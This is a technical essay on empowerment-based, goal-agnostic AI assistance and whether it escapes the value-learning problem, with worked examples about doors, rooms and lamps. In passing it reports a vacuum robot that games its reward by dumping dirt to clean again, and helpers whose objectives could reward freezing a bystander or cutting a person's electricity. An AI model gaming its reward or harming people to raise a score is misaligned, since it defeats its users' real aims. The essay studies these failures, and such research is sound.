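# Whether goal-agnostic assistance escapes or relocates the value-learning problem

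## What is goal-agnostic assistance, and which problem is it meant to avoid?

Goal-agnostic assistance is an approach to building AI systems and robots that help people without estimating what a particular person currently wants. The more usual method is to infer the person's goal from their behavior and then help them reach it. A goal-agnostic system tries to give the person more options, on the theory that this makes them better able to reach whatever goal they have. The best-known measure of these options is *empowerment*, a quantity from information theory. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have developed the approach since the mid-2010s. They disagree about how much it depends on knowledge of human values.

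*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that operates four doors, A to D, for a person who wants to go through C. A robot that guesses the person's goal mistakes it for B and opens the wrong door. A robot that instead scores the person's options opens both B and C. It leaves A and D closed because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C. Below, *the helper* means the robot or AI system, and *the person* means the human it assists.

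### Learning what people want

The robot that guessed B was attempting a small piece of *value learning*, which means finding out what people want or value so that an AI system can act on it. Norbert Wiener described the worry behind value learning in 1960, when he warned that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interfere with had better be sure it is the purpose they really have. People are bad at writing such purposes down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for the act of cleaning up dirt. The best policy under that reward is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over.

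If designers cannot write the reward down, the helper may be able to infer it from behaviour. This is called *reward inference*, or *goal inference* when the unknown is a goal such as a door. The standard technique, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal or nearly optimal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the inference into a two-player game, now called an *assistance game*. The helper and the person act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The helper starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of θ and updates it as it watches the person. Both players do better once the helper has a clear idea of θ, so the person has a reason to teach and the helper to learn, although nobody programmed either behaviour.

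In one of their examples, the helper's success depends on reading the person correctly. The person and the helper make paperclips and staples, where a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. The person goes first and makes two items. The helper then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Ninety paperclips are worth 90θ, while the even batch is worth 50 whatever θ is, so the helper should make only paperclips if its average estimate of θ exceeds 5/9. If θ is really 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples and, working alone, would make two of them. If they do the same here, a helper that expects people to act as if alone, and that began with all values of θ equally likely, will lower its average estimate to 0.25 and make 90 staples. Those are worth about 46 to the person, less than the even batch. A person who foresees this will instead make one of each to signal a near-even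 preference, which works only if the helper recognises the signal.

What a helper can infer from a person's action therefore depends on its *human model*, its assumptions about which actions the person can take and how they choose among them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states formally that the helper's belief changes with both the observed action and the person's entire policy, which affects the likelihood the helper assigns to that action. A wrong human model is the first of two failures that motivate goal-agnostic help.

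Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward passes a given threshold. They concluded that very mild departures can produce very large errors. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also constructed small, adversarially chosen biases that lead to arbitrarily large errors. But they identified assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most linearly with the error in the human model. The two results are compatible because the linear bound depends on those added assumptions. Misspecification therefore does not always ruin reward inference, but checking whether the assumptions hold for real people would seem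 to require a fairly good account of how people choose, and such accounts are scarce.

The second failure occurs when the list of candidate goals omits the true one. A helper that updates by Bayes' rule can only redistribute probability among the goals it started with. If it considers only doors A and B, and the person walks towards C, it will grow more confident in whichever of A and B is nearer to C, and more observation will make the error worse. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu et al., 2020) points out that even methods that keep a full distribution over objectives treat the person's actions as evidence about which hypothesis is right, without checking whether any of them is right.

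This second failure is less serious than it was in 2020. Earlier work on shared autonomy, in which a person and a robot control a machine together, often limited goals to locations or to behaviours the robot had already seen. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses foundation models to infer goals such as "open the oven", which may change during the interaction. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) maintains a changing distribution over goals written in ordinary language. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled assistance games from fewer than 20 possible goals to more than 10<sup>400</sup>, using a version of the video game Minecraft in which the helper has to work out which house the person is building. With a simulated person, their helper cut the number of blocks the person had to place or break from about 200 to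 158 and built 27 per cent of the house itself. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the helper than without it. A helper can evidently infer goals from a huge set when the goals have structure. But it still needs a human model, and Laidlaw and colleagues call an accurate one essential.

Some researchers doubt that people have fixed preferences for an assistant to infer. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) notes that people pursue their stated goals suboptimally, may not know those goals, and change their preferences. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) objects that assistance games assume a true utility function exists and the helper can identify it.

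### Scoring options

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses the term "goal-agnostic assistance" for methods that can help people without modelling their goals. The objective of such a method contains no estimate of what the person currently wants, but it may still refer to goals that people might have. For example, Heitzig and Potham's helper scores how well a person could attain each of a wide range of possible goals, without estimating which of them the person has. Their working hypothesis is that such a helper can be useful as well as safe.

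Most of the literature uses empowerment, in which no goal appears at all, actual or possible, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, observe. Let *s* be the current state of the world, *A* a sequence of actions the person might take over the next *T* steps, and *S<sub>T</sub>* the state at the end. Empowerment is then

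$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S_T \mid s), \quad \text{where} \quad I(A; S_T \mid s) = H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid A, s).$$

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and *I* is *mutual information*, the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first entropy is the uncertainty about the outcome before we know the person's actions, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know them. If the person's actions make no difference to the outcome, the two entropies are equal and the mutual information is zero.

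Its size also depends on how often the person takes each action, written *p*(*a*). The largest value that any mixture of actions could produce is called the *channel capacity*, a term from communication engineering for the most information a noisy line can carry. The mixture that achieves this maximum is used only to score the state. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give the example of an agent that prefers to stand where it could jump off a cliff but doesn't intend to jump. A variant called effective empowerment uses the person's actual behaviour instead of the maximising mixture.

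In a deterministic world, each action sequence has exactly one result, so the second entropy is zero and only *H*(*S<sub>T</sub>*) is left to maximise. Entropy over *n* outcomes is greatest when all are equally likely, and its value is then log<sub>2</sub> *n*. Empowerment in such a world is therefore the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*, their introduction to the subject. A person who can get to any one of four rooms has log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits of empowerment.

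In the door example, if staying put counts as one outcome, the person has one outcome and 0 bits when every door is shut. Opening B gives two outcomes and 1 bit. Opening B and C gives three outcomes and about 1.58 bits, and opening A and D as well doesn't change the score. Randomness lowers the score. A lift that serves two floors but stops at the wrong one on one trip in ten gives its passenger 0.53 bits, while a reliable lift would give 1. A helper with this objective can therefore raise the score by repairing the lift as well as by opening doors.

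Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed the measure in *Empowerment* because they wanted one utility function that would suit any organism. They saw sugar around a bacterium, status in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account as versions of one good, having more options, and summed up the resulting advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". Their measure was of the agent's own empowerment. In 2017 Salge and Polani applied it to humans, with a robot that chooses its actions to raise a person's empowerment. In one simulation, the robot does this by standing in the way of a laser that blocks the person's path. Du and colleagues then added human empowerment to the reward of a learning helper and tested it with people playing a lunar-landing game, as far as they knew the first successful use with real users. Because calculating capacity takes a lot of computation,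 they substituted the spread of end states over random simulated runs. Myers and colleagues used effective empowerment, which they could estimate with learned representations in larger settings such as the cooperative cooking game Overcooked.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) extends this approach to language models. It trains a writing and coding assistant to supply the longest continuation whose likelihood under a language model stays above a threshold. A person exercises little choice over predictable text, so the assistant fills in the boilerplate and leaves the design decisions to the programmer.

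### What the objective still needs

Klyubin and colleagues thought the greatest strength of their measure was that nobody has to assign meaning to an agent's sensor states from outside. That is plausible when an agent scores itself, because its own sensors determine which outcomes count as different. But Salge and Polani acknowledge that a helper scoring somebody else must be able to identify the human, know what the human can do and perceive, and have a model that predicts the results. They also call the time horizon the "central free parameter" of the computation.

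Most of these inputs can be identified from the formula. The variable *A* requires a human model. Door A adds nothing to the score only because the helper knows that the person does not fit through it. The variable *S<sub>T</sub>* requires a *state representation*, the description of the world that determines which outcomes count as different. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, turning a page with the left hand or the right leads to the same outcome if only the page visible at the end counts, but to different outcomes if the feel of the moving hand counts too. *T* is the *horizon*, how far ahead effects count, so a door onto a long corridor is worth little to a helper that looks three steps ahead. Another input is the beneficiary, the person whose actions *A* describes. The formula works equally well for anyone in the building, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* shows that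 helping one user can leave a bystander with less empowerment than before.

Needing inputs is not in itself an objection, since some of them are plain matters of fact. For example, we can use a tape measure to check whether the person fits through door A. It is harder to decide how to count door D, which leads to the same place as C by a different route. If the representation records only where the person ends up, D duplicates C. If it also records the route, D adds a fourth outcome and the score rises from 1.58 bits to 2. The choice of representation can also affect which doors the helper should open. If the helper can open only two, B and C score higher than C and D when only the destination is recorded, but the two pairs tie when the route is recorded as well. We can't choose between these representations by measuring the building, because the choice depends on whether the route matters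 to the person.

The contrast between these two doors suggests a test for the whole approach, with three possible verdicts:

- The value-learning problem is **escaped** if no input needs knowledge of what people value.
- It is **relocated** if reasonable settings of an input rank the helper's actions differently and only a value judgment can decide between them.
- It is **reduced** if the remaining judgments are fewer, more widely shared or less harmful when wrong.

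A goal-agnostic objective relocates the value-learning problem only if the choice between its settings changes the help a person gets and measurement can't settle that choice. Two settings that give different scores but the same ranking lead to the same help, so choosing between them doesn't relocate the problem. Nor does a dispute that measurement can settle, which is ordinary engineering. Whether the objective reduces the problem depends on how it compares with reward inference as it actually performs, including in helpers like the one in Minecraft that cope with an enormous set of goals. An objective could both relocate and reduce the problem if the judgment it requires, such as whether routes count, is easier to get right than a guess at which door the person wants.

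## Does the helper need a model of how the person acts?

The two versions of empowerment differ in how they model the person's actions. Capacity uses the highest-scoring mixture of actions, while effective empowerment, the objective in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, uses the person's actual *policy*, the probability that they choose each action in each state. Capacity needs no record of the person's habits, but it includes a door even if the person never uses it or doesn't know how to open it. Effective empowerment leaves out such doors, but it depends on behaviour that already reflects the person's wants, their habits and the obstacles they have faced.

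### Two ways to fill in the formula

Both measures start from the same quantity. Let *P*(·|*s*, *a*) be the probabilities of the later states if the person takes action *a* in state *s*. Let *P<sub>p</sub>*(·|*s*) be the average of those probabilities when the person chooses actions at the rates *p*(*a*). Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, write mutual information as a weighted average over actions:

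$$I_p(s) = \sum_a p(a)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\big\|\,P_p(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

*D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one distribution departs from another. An action has a large divergence when it takes the person somewhere they would otherwise seldom end up. If π<sub>H</sub> is the person's actual policy, the two measures are

$$\text{capacity}(s) = \max_{p} I_p(s), \qquad \text{effective empowerment}(s) = I_{\pi_H}(s).$$

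Take a hall with four doors, each of which reliably leads to its own room. The choice of door settles the outcome, so the mutual information is just the entropy of the person's choices. Capacity is 2 bits for everybody, as with the four rooms earlier, while effective empowerment varies with the person:

| How the person chooses | Capacity | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Always door 1 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
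| Door 1 with probability 0.7, the others 0.1 each | 2 bits | 1.36 bits |
| Wanders aimlessly, each door equally often | 2 bits | 2 bits |

If the helper adds a fifth door that none of these people ever uses, capacity rises by 0.32 bits, to log<sub>2</sub> 5, and every figure in the last column stays the same.

These quantities have no settled names. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call them potential and effective empowerment. They trace the distinction to a 2011 thesis by Philippe Capdepuy, who called the second "actualized". *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "on-policy empowerment" for the version that depends on the policy.

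The difference between the two scores matters only if it changes what the helper does, which it can. Suppose a blockage behind door 2 diverts anyone who uses it into room 1, and doors 3 and 4 are locked. The person uses doors 1 and 2 equally often and would never use the other two. The helper has time for one job. If it clears the blockage, both measures equal 1 bit. If it unlocks doors 3 and 4 instead, capacity is log<sub>2</sub> 3 = 1.58 bits, but effective empowerment is still zero because the person always ends up in room 1. The helper will therefore unlock the doors if it maximises capacity, but clear the blockage if it maximises effective empowerment.

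Observation can establish that the person would never use doors 3 and 4, but not whether access to a room they never enter is worth having. Most people would value access to a room that leads to a fire escape and might not care about access to a broom cupboard. By the test set out earlier, the choice between capacity and effective empowerment relocates the value-learning problem, at least in cases like this one.

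To measure how often such cases arise, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random one-step environments with 50 states each. A simulated person had eight actions and five equally likely goals, and always took the action most likely to reach the current goal. In 57.8 per cent of the environments, the state with the highest capacity was also the one where the person's actual behaviour carried the most information. The disagreements were mostly mild. On average, the state that was best on actual behaviour was at the 98.3rd percentile for capacity. But every outcome in these environments was a goal the person might have, so none was useless. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that this design favours agreement.

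### What capacity takes for granted

To calculate capacity, the helper needs a list of the person's possible actions, including ones the person has never tried, and a prediction of each action's effect. In a grid of movable blocks, Du and colleagues had the helper assume that the person could step into any free neighbouring square. That assumption is safe in a grid, but it is harder to make safe assumptions about what people with different skills and knowledge can do.

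Suppose door 4 has a keypad, and the horizon is long enough for the person to type in a code. Some sequence of key presses opens the door, so capacity remains 2 bits even if nobody has told the person the code. Telling them would be the obvious way to help, but it wouldn't change the score. The designers could fix this by excluding sequences the person doesn't know, which would lower the score to 1.58 bits until the helper shares the code, but they would then need a model of what the person knows. Heitzig and Potham object more generally that capacity ignores bounded rationality, the limits on what people can work out and carry out.

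The gap between what a person could do and what they are likely to do widens quickly with the number of steps. Jung and colleagues simulated a taxi with six basic actions, which allow 6<sup>3</sup> = 216 three-step plans. The maximisation may put any probability on any of these plans, although a real driver would consider only a handful.

Designers must also decide whether to assume that the person reacts to events. The original definition fixes the sequence of actions in advance, and Du and colleagues kept this assumption. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let each action depend on everything that has happened so far, which can raise the score but never lower it. Someone who sees a door stick and pushes again has more control than someone who follows a plan blindly. Which version suits a particular person depends on how attentive they are, so choosing between them requires knowing more about that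 person.

A helper that maximises capacity also has to predict what the person will actually do, because its reward depends on the states the person reaches. Du and colleagues treated the person's unknown policy as part of the environment, so the helper learns where the person tends to walk in the same way as it learns how blocks move. This kind of model raises no question of value, since better data will improve it and anyone can check its predictions.

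### How a helper learns from behaviour

The practical attraction of effective empowerment is that designers can estimate it from what actually happens. They don't need to work out the consequences of actions nobody takes. Myers and colleagues define the full objective as

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here π<sub>R</sub> is the helper's policy, *a<sup>H</sup><sub>t</sub>* is the person's action at step *t*, and *s*<sup>+</sup> is the state a random number of steps later. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead *s*<sup>+</sup> tends to lie and how much weight later steps get. This formula treats each action separately and adds up the results over the whole interaction, unlike the capacity formula.

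Their algorithm, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), repeats the following loop:

1. The helper and the person act together, and the program stores the states and both parties' actions.
2. The program draws pairs from the store. Each pair consists of one moment and a state that followed it.
3. It trains three neural networks that turn their inputs into vectors. The network φ encodes the current state with both parties' actions, φ′ encodes the state with the helper's action only, and ψ encodes the later state. Training raises the inner product of vectors that belong to the same pair and lowers it for mismatched ones, which is why the method is called contrastive.
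4. It subtracts one inner product from the other to get the helper's reward.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the helper's policy to earn more of this reward, and the loop starts again.

The subtraction works because each inner product settles at the logarithm of a ratio. For φ, the ratio compares the probability of the later state, given both actions, with how common that state is overall. For φ′, it makes the same comparison without the person's action. The overall frequency cancels, leaving

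$$(\phi - \phi')^{\top}\psi(s^+) \;\approx\; \log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)} + \text{constant}.$$

The average of the logarithm is the mutual information in the objective, and the constant doesn't affect which policy is best. In the four-door hall, one person takes door 1 with probability 0.7 and each of the other doors with probability 0.1. When they take door 1, the helper earns log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.7) = 0.51 bits. When they take any other door, it earns log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits, more than six times as much. The average over many visits is 1.36 bits.

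The person's policy does not appear explicitly in this calculation, but the denominator depends on it. φ′ predicts the later state without the person's action as an input, so it has to average over the actions the person usually takes.

### What the observed behaviour brings with it

People act differently depending on their goals. If the helper can't see the goal *g*, the policy it observes is an average:

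$$\pi_H(a \mid s) = \sum_g p(g)\, \pi_H(a \mid s, g).$$

The weight *p*(*g*) is how often the person pursues goal *g*. Suppose room 1 is a study, the other three rooms each serve a different purpose, and the person always chooses the door to the room they want. If they want the study 70 per cent of the time and each other room 10 per cent of the time, the 1.36 bits are the entropy of their goals.

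These frequencies affect which repairs the helper makes. A fault that sends users of door 1 into room 2 would reduce effective empowerment by 0.43 bits, while a fault that sends users of door 4 into room 3 would reduce it by only 0.20. Either fault would reduce capacity by 0.42 bits. The helper would therefore repair the way to the study first, because the person wants the study more often. The person's preferences thus influence the helper through the data, even though it was not told about them and has no variable for them.

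Averaged behaviour still reflects a person's goals, but only crudely, because it weights them by frequency, which is a poor guide to importance. A person may go to the study every day and to a hospital once a year without caring more about the study. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who analyse the same averaged behaviour, state their assumption about goal frequencies explicitly and make them equal unless they say otherwise. When a helper learns from recorded behaviour instead, nobody sets the frequencies or has occasion to question them.

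Habits formed under constraint also affect effective empowerment. Suppose door 2 was too heavy for the person for years, so they stopped trying it. A helper that fixes the hinges gains nothing as long as the person keeps walking past. The person might adapt, and Myers and colleagues consider a person who updates their policy alongside the helper. If this person began to use door 2 on one visit in ten, their effective empowerment would rise from 0 to 0.47 bits. But the helper has to leave the door working long enough for the person to adapt, and its training has to cover that period. If the helper relied on a fixed record of past behaviour, the habit of avoiding the door would keep lowering the value it assigned to the repair.

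Purposeful behaviour also scores low, because mutual information depends on variation. Someone who always goes straight to what they want scores 0 bits in a state that reveals their goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues even say that maximising this kind of information and pursuing a goal "are opposite activities", since maximising it requires randomness, which pursuing a goal tends to eliminate.

The score depends on how much the helper can predict as well as on what the person does. Someone who visits the four rooms equally often but follows a weekly timetable has an effective empowerment of 2 bits if the recorded state omits the day of the week and 0 bits if it includes it, even though they behave the same way in both cases. In their proofs, Myers and colleagues condition on the whole history of states and human actions. A person with steady aims becomes more predictable as that history grows.

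A predictable choice may still matter a great deal to the person. Someone who would always refuse a medical treatment has 0 bits of effective empowerment at that decision, and would still have 0 bits if the helper took the decision away, although capacity would fall from 1 bit to 0. Effective empowerment therefore gives a helper no reason to protect an option the person reliably declines, however strongly they would object to losing it.

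### A geometric picture that fits only capacity

Myers and colleagues explain their objective geometrically. Each action the person could take leads to a distribution over future states, and these distributions mark out a region. The region is larger when the person has more control, so the helper should try to enlarge it. They support this in Remark 3.1 by equating mutual information with the largest divergence between the average distribution and any achievable one.

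The remark is false for some policies in the four-door hall. For the person who takes door 1 with probability 0.7, the divergences are 0.51 bits for door 1 and 3.32 for each of the others. The mutual information is their weighted average, 1.36, but it would be 3.32 if the remark were true. For the person who always takes door 1, the mutual information is zero and the largest divergence is infinite, because the average future gives the other rooms zero probability.

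The identity does hold at the mixture that achieves capacity. There, every action in use has the same divergence, and no unused action has a larger one. Otherwise, shifting some probability towards an action with a larger divergence would raise the score. With four doors, the optimum is an even mixture, and each divergence is 2 bits. Ji and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, prove the general version for capacity but do not extend it to arbitrary policies.

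The error doesn't affect the ESR algorithm, because its reward estimates the average, not the maximum. But it weakens the explanation of why the objective is a good one. A fifth door that the person never uses enlarges the region of achievable futures without changing their effective empowerment. If help is valuable because it enlarges that region, then capacity is the right measure of its value.

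### What the experiments actually measured

It is easy to misread the evidence in this field, because several papers define one measure and calculate another.

| Work | Behaviour assumed in the definition | Behaviour used in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | The mixture with the highest score | Sampled runs, scored by the number or the spread of end states |
| Myers and colleagues | The person's actual policy | Behaviour sampled from simulated people |
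| *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* | The person's actual policy | A language model's predictions |
| *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* | Everyone's actual policies | Uniformly random moves |

In their grid experiments, Du and colleagues sampled 1,000 runs and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. With deterministic moves and enough runs, this equals capacity. They also tried the proxy from their lunar-landing study, the variance of the end states. Variance depends on how far apart the end states are rather than how many there are. Two rooms ten metres apart have a variance of 25 and a capacity of 1 bit, while ten rooms in a row, one metre apart, have a variance of 8.25 and a capacity of 3.32 bits, so the two measures rank them in opposite orders. The lunar-landing user study is good evidence for the variance proxy in that game, but weaker evidence for capacity.

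*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* defines effective empowerment under the actual policies and credits it to Du and colleagues and to Myers and colleagues. But its published procedure draws all the moves at random. This makes a large difference because the simulated people in its experiments are route planners that head for their goals, and the state includes those goals. Under the stated definition, their empowerment scores should be close to zero almost everywhere.

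Assuming that the person moves at random is a third human model, and its results differ from those of the other two. If four of a person's five moves lead to one square and the fifth leads to another, choosing each move with equal probability gives 0.72 bits, while capacity is 1 bit. The assumption may also have affected what the helper did, since the researchers suggest that modelling a bystander as a random walker reduced the helper's incentive to freeze that bystander in place.

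The same paper illustrates effective empowerment with two agents in locked rooms, one of whom has a key. It says that this agent has more empowerment because it could use the key to reach other places, "even if it does not choose to do so". That is a fair description of capacity, but under effective empowerment a key that the agent doesn't use adds nothing.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* states that an exact calculation would require the true human policy, which is unavailable. The method replaces the mutual information with an upper bound, the entropy of what the person writes next, and estimates this entropy from the probability that a pre-trained language model assigns to the text that followed. Another language model, rather than people, wrote the training texts, which were attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems.

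The researchers also withheld the problem statement from the model that made the predictions. If the model had been given it, it could presumably have predicted more of each solution, and the assistant would have learned to write more of the program. How much the assistant leaves to the programmer therefore depends on how much information the predicting model has about the programmer's goal.

This rough stand-in was good enough to be useful. In a study with 18 programmers, 78 per cent said they would enjoy using the resulting assistant more than a baseline that wrote up to 20 tokens (word fragments) at a time. But human preferences played a part in this result, because the researchers chose a looser setting than in the simulations after pilot participants tended to prefer it. By the paper's formula, the assistant learned completions with a probability above about 6 per cent in the user study,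 compared with about 80 per cent in the simulations.

### Does effective empowerment avoid a human model?

Myers and colleagues write that their objective helps people reach "the desired states, not all states, without assuming a human model". The two parts of this claim are in tension, because the only evidence of which states a person desires is their behaviour, and treating behaviour as evidence of desire already assumes something about how people act. The paper makes more explicit assumptions when it argues that the objective raises the person's reward. The proof requires that the person is noisily rational and that their possible rewards are evenly spread.

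The algorithm also takes the person's policy as an input. It only needs the actions the policy produces and does not use their probabilities, so a living person could in principle supply them. But the helper learns by trial and error, and single runs took five to ten hours on an accelerated simulator, so Myers and colleagues trained it with simulated partners. For Overcooked, they used a policy that earlier researchers had trained to imitate human players, which is a human model in the ordinary sense.

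Their best defence is that the method requires much less than reward inference does. The helper must be able to observe the person's actions, but those actions need not result from optimising anything. This is an advantage because a helper that only records how actions affect outcomes can't misread what a choice reveals about the person's reward, as the helper did in the earlier paperclip example. If someone takes door 1 on 70 per cent of visits, their score is 1.36 bits whether they are rational, biased or following a superstition. In this respect effective empowerment reduces the problem, although Myers and colleagues acknowledge that a person's actions may be hard to observe outside a simulation.

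But the helper can't tell those cases apart, and sometimes it needs to. Two people might both take door 1 on 70 per cent of visits and each other door on 10 per cent. One has four different goals and always picks the right door. The other always wants room 1 but has poor eyesight and picks the wrong door three times in ten. Both score 1.36 bits. Clear labels on the doors would let the second person reach room 1 every time, but would reduce their effective empowerment to zero.

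Ruiz-Serra and colleagues split the information in a person's behaviour into a part that reveals the goal and a part that remains once the goal is known, such as noise or experimentation. All 1.36 bits are about goals for the first person, and none are for the second. But calculating the split requires knowing how the person would act under each goal they might have. Heitzig and Potham accept that requirement and base their measure of power on a model of how people act given their goals.

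## Who decides which outcomes count as different?

Capacity and effective empowerment assume different models of the person, but both measure the link between the person's actions and the later state *S<sub>T</sub>*. Somebody has to decide what *S<sub>T</sub>* includes. If it includes only the person's location, switching on a lamp doesn't change *S<sub>T</sub>*. As with door D, this choice can change what the helper does as well as the score.

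### Renaming and merging states

Mutual information depends on the probabilities of the states, not on their names. If the designers relabel the kitchen as 17 and the study as 42, every score stays the same, as long as each room has its own label. The designers can therefore calculate the scores without specifying what a kitchen is for.

Merging states is another matter. Let *f* turn each detailed state into a coarser one, for example by keeping the room and dropping the lights. The chain rule for mutual information gives

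$$I(A; S_T \mid s) = I(A; f(S_T) \mid s) + I(A; S_T \mid f(S_T), s).$$

The last term is the information that the person's actions carry about the details once we know the coarse state. It is never negative, so merging states can lower the score but can't raise it. This is the *data-processing inequality*. The inequality holds for every way of choosing actions, including the best one, so it applies to capacity as well as effective empowerment.

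The last term is zero if the merged states differ only in ways the person can't influence, so leaving out the weather doesn't change the score. Leaving out the lights lowers the score if the person can work them, and the helper gets no credit for that part of the person's control. A helper that counts only locations wouldn't raise its score by mending a lamp. It could even cut off the electricity without lowering its score, as long as the person could still find their way in the dark.

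### A fifth room or three light switches

Suppose a person can reach four rooms, and the helper has time either to unlock a fifth or to install three light switches, each for a lamp in a different one of the four. The person has time to set the lamps as they like and then walk to any room. Because everything works reliably, capacity is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes.

| What the description records | Fifth room unlocked | Switches installed |
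|---|---|---|
| Location | log<sub>2</sub> 5 = 2.32 bits | log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits |
| Location, and whether a lamp is on there | 2.32 bits | log<sub>2</sub> 7 = 2.81 bits |
| Location and the number of lamps on | 2.32 bits | log<sub>2</sub> 16 = 4 bits |
| Location and the setting of each lamp | 2.32 bits | log<sub>2</sub> 32 = 5 bits |

The helper unlocks the fifth room if only location counts, and installs the switches under any of the other descriptions. The ranking reverses because dropping the lamps from the fullest description lowers the score for installing the switches by 3 bits but doesn't change the score for unlocking the room.

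The margin in the bottom row is large because each new switch doubles the number of outcomes, while each new room adds only one. A person can be in only one room at a time, but the lamps are independent of the person's location and of each other. One switch already brings the total to 3 bits, and to match three switches the helper would have to unlock 28 more rooms. A helper that records every variable will therefore tend to favour many small independent controls over one more place to go. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this tendency can leave a person with many working switches but unable to reach any of their goals.

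We can measure whether the switches work and how large the fifth room is, but we can't determine by measuring the building whether a lit study and a dark study are two outcomes or one. Somebody who reads at night would probably say two, while somebody who needs a bedroom for a child may think the lamps don't matter. The choice of description therefore relocates the value-learning problem, by the test set out at the start. Philosophers who try to measure freedom by counting options face the same difficulty.

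### Why not record everything?

If designers try to avoid the judgment by recording every detail, then with enough detail every situation scores the same. Salge, Glackin and Polani imagine an agent that senses its position and every action it has taken. Each sequence of actions then leads to a different outcome, so capacity is the logarithm of the number of sequences, wherever the agent is. With five possible moves and ten steps, that is 10 log<sub>2</sub> 5 = 23.2 bits. A prisoner in a locked cell would also score 23.2 bits, because pushing against the north wall and pushing against the south wall would count as different outcomes, so a helper using this description would have no reason to open the cell.

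They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods who know so much and have so much power that the world has no structure for them to act on. They leave the right level of detail as an open research question.

Without noise, a continuous quantity such as position can carry unlimited information and capacity can be infinite, so designers have to add noise or divide the range into cells. Dividing it into cells creates artefacts. In an example from the same researchers, a program rounds positions to the nearest whole number while an agent moves 0.2 at a time. At 1.5 the agent can reach two different cells, but at 1.0 every move leaves it in the same one. The agent has equal control in both places, yet a helper that relied on these cells would have a reason to move the person to a boundary between them.

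Adding noise removes the boundaries, but then someone has to set the noise level. If the noise is Gaussian, the capacity for each independent direction is ½ log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *v*/*n*), where *v* is the variance of the movement the person can produce and *n* is the variance of the noise. Suppose the helper can either clear a corridor, which gives the person a spread of 10 metres along one line, or steady the person's hand, which gives a spread of 10 centimetres in each of three directions. With noise of 10 centimetres, clearing the corridor gives 6.6 bits and steadying the hand gives 1.5. With noise of one millimetre, the corridor gives 13.3 bits and the hand 19.9, because the finer resolution adds bits in all three of the hand's directions but in only one for the corridor.

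An engineer can measure the noise in a real sensor, but a simulation that computes positions to many decimal places has no natural noise level. Whoever sets one also decides how much fine control matters compared with reach.

### What existing systems count

Klyubin and colleagues showed the effect of the description by calculating an agent's empowerment over five steps from every square of a grid world with a box in the middle. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, every square scored the same. When its sensors also reported where the box was, the squares near the box scored highest, because different paths to the same square left the box in different places. Only the sensors differed between these two cases. When the box was fixed, sensing it made no difference, as the data-processing argument predicts for something the agent can't influence.

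Salge, Glackin and Polani suggest, based on this experiment, that designers who want an agent to concentrate on changing its location could calculate its empowerment from a location sensor alone. This is sound engineering advice, but it also means that designers can give an agent something close to a goal just by choosing what it records.

In Du and colleagues' grid world, the helper counts the distinct positions in which the person and the blocks end up. The person can't lift the blocks, so if only the person moves in the sampled runs, recording the blocks' positions doesn't change the count. Recording the person's position matters a great deal because every goal in the experiment was a square of the grid. This way of describing outcomes therefore distinguished exactly those the simulated person might want. The helper's success is evidence that counting options works when the description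 fits the goals, but it tells us little about how to find such a description for somebody whose aims may not be places.

The lunar-landing proxy, the variance of the final states, also has the drawback of depending on units. Switching from metres to centimetres leaves mutual information unchanged but multiplies a variance by 10,000. Suppose one kind of help gives the person a spread of 1 metre in position and another gives 0.5 radians in the craft's angle. The variances are 1 and 0.25, so control over position scores higher. If the program stores angles in degrees, the second variance becomes about 821, and control over angle scores higher.

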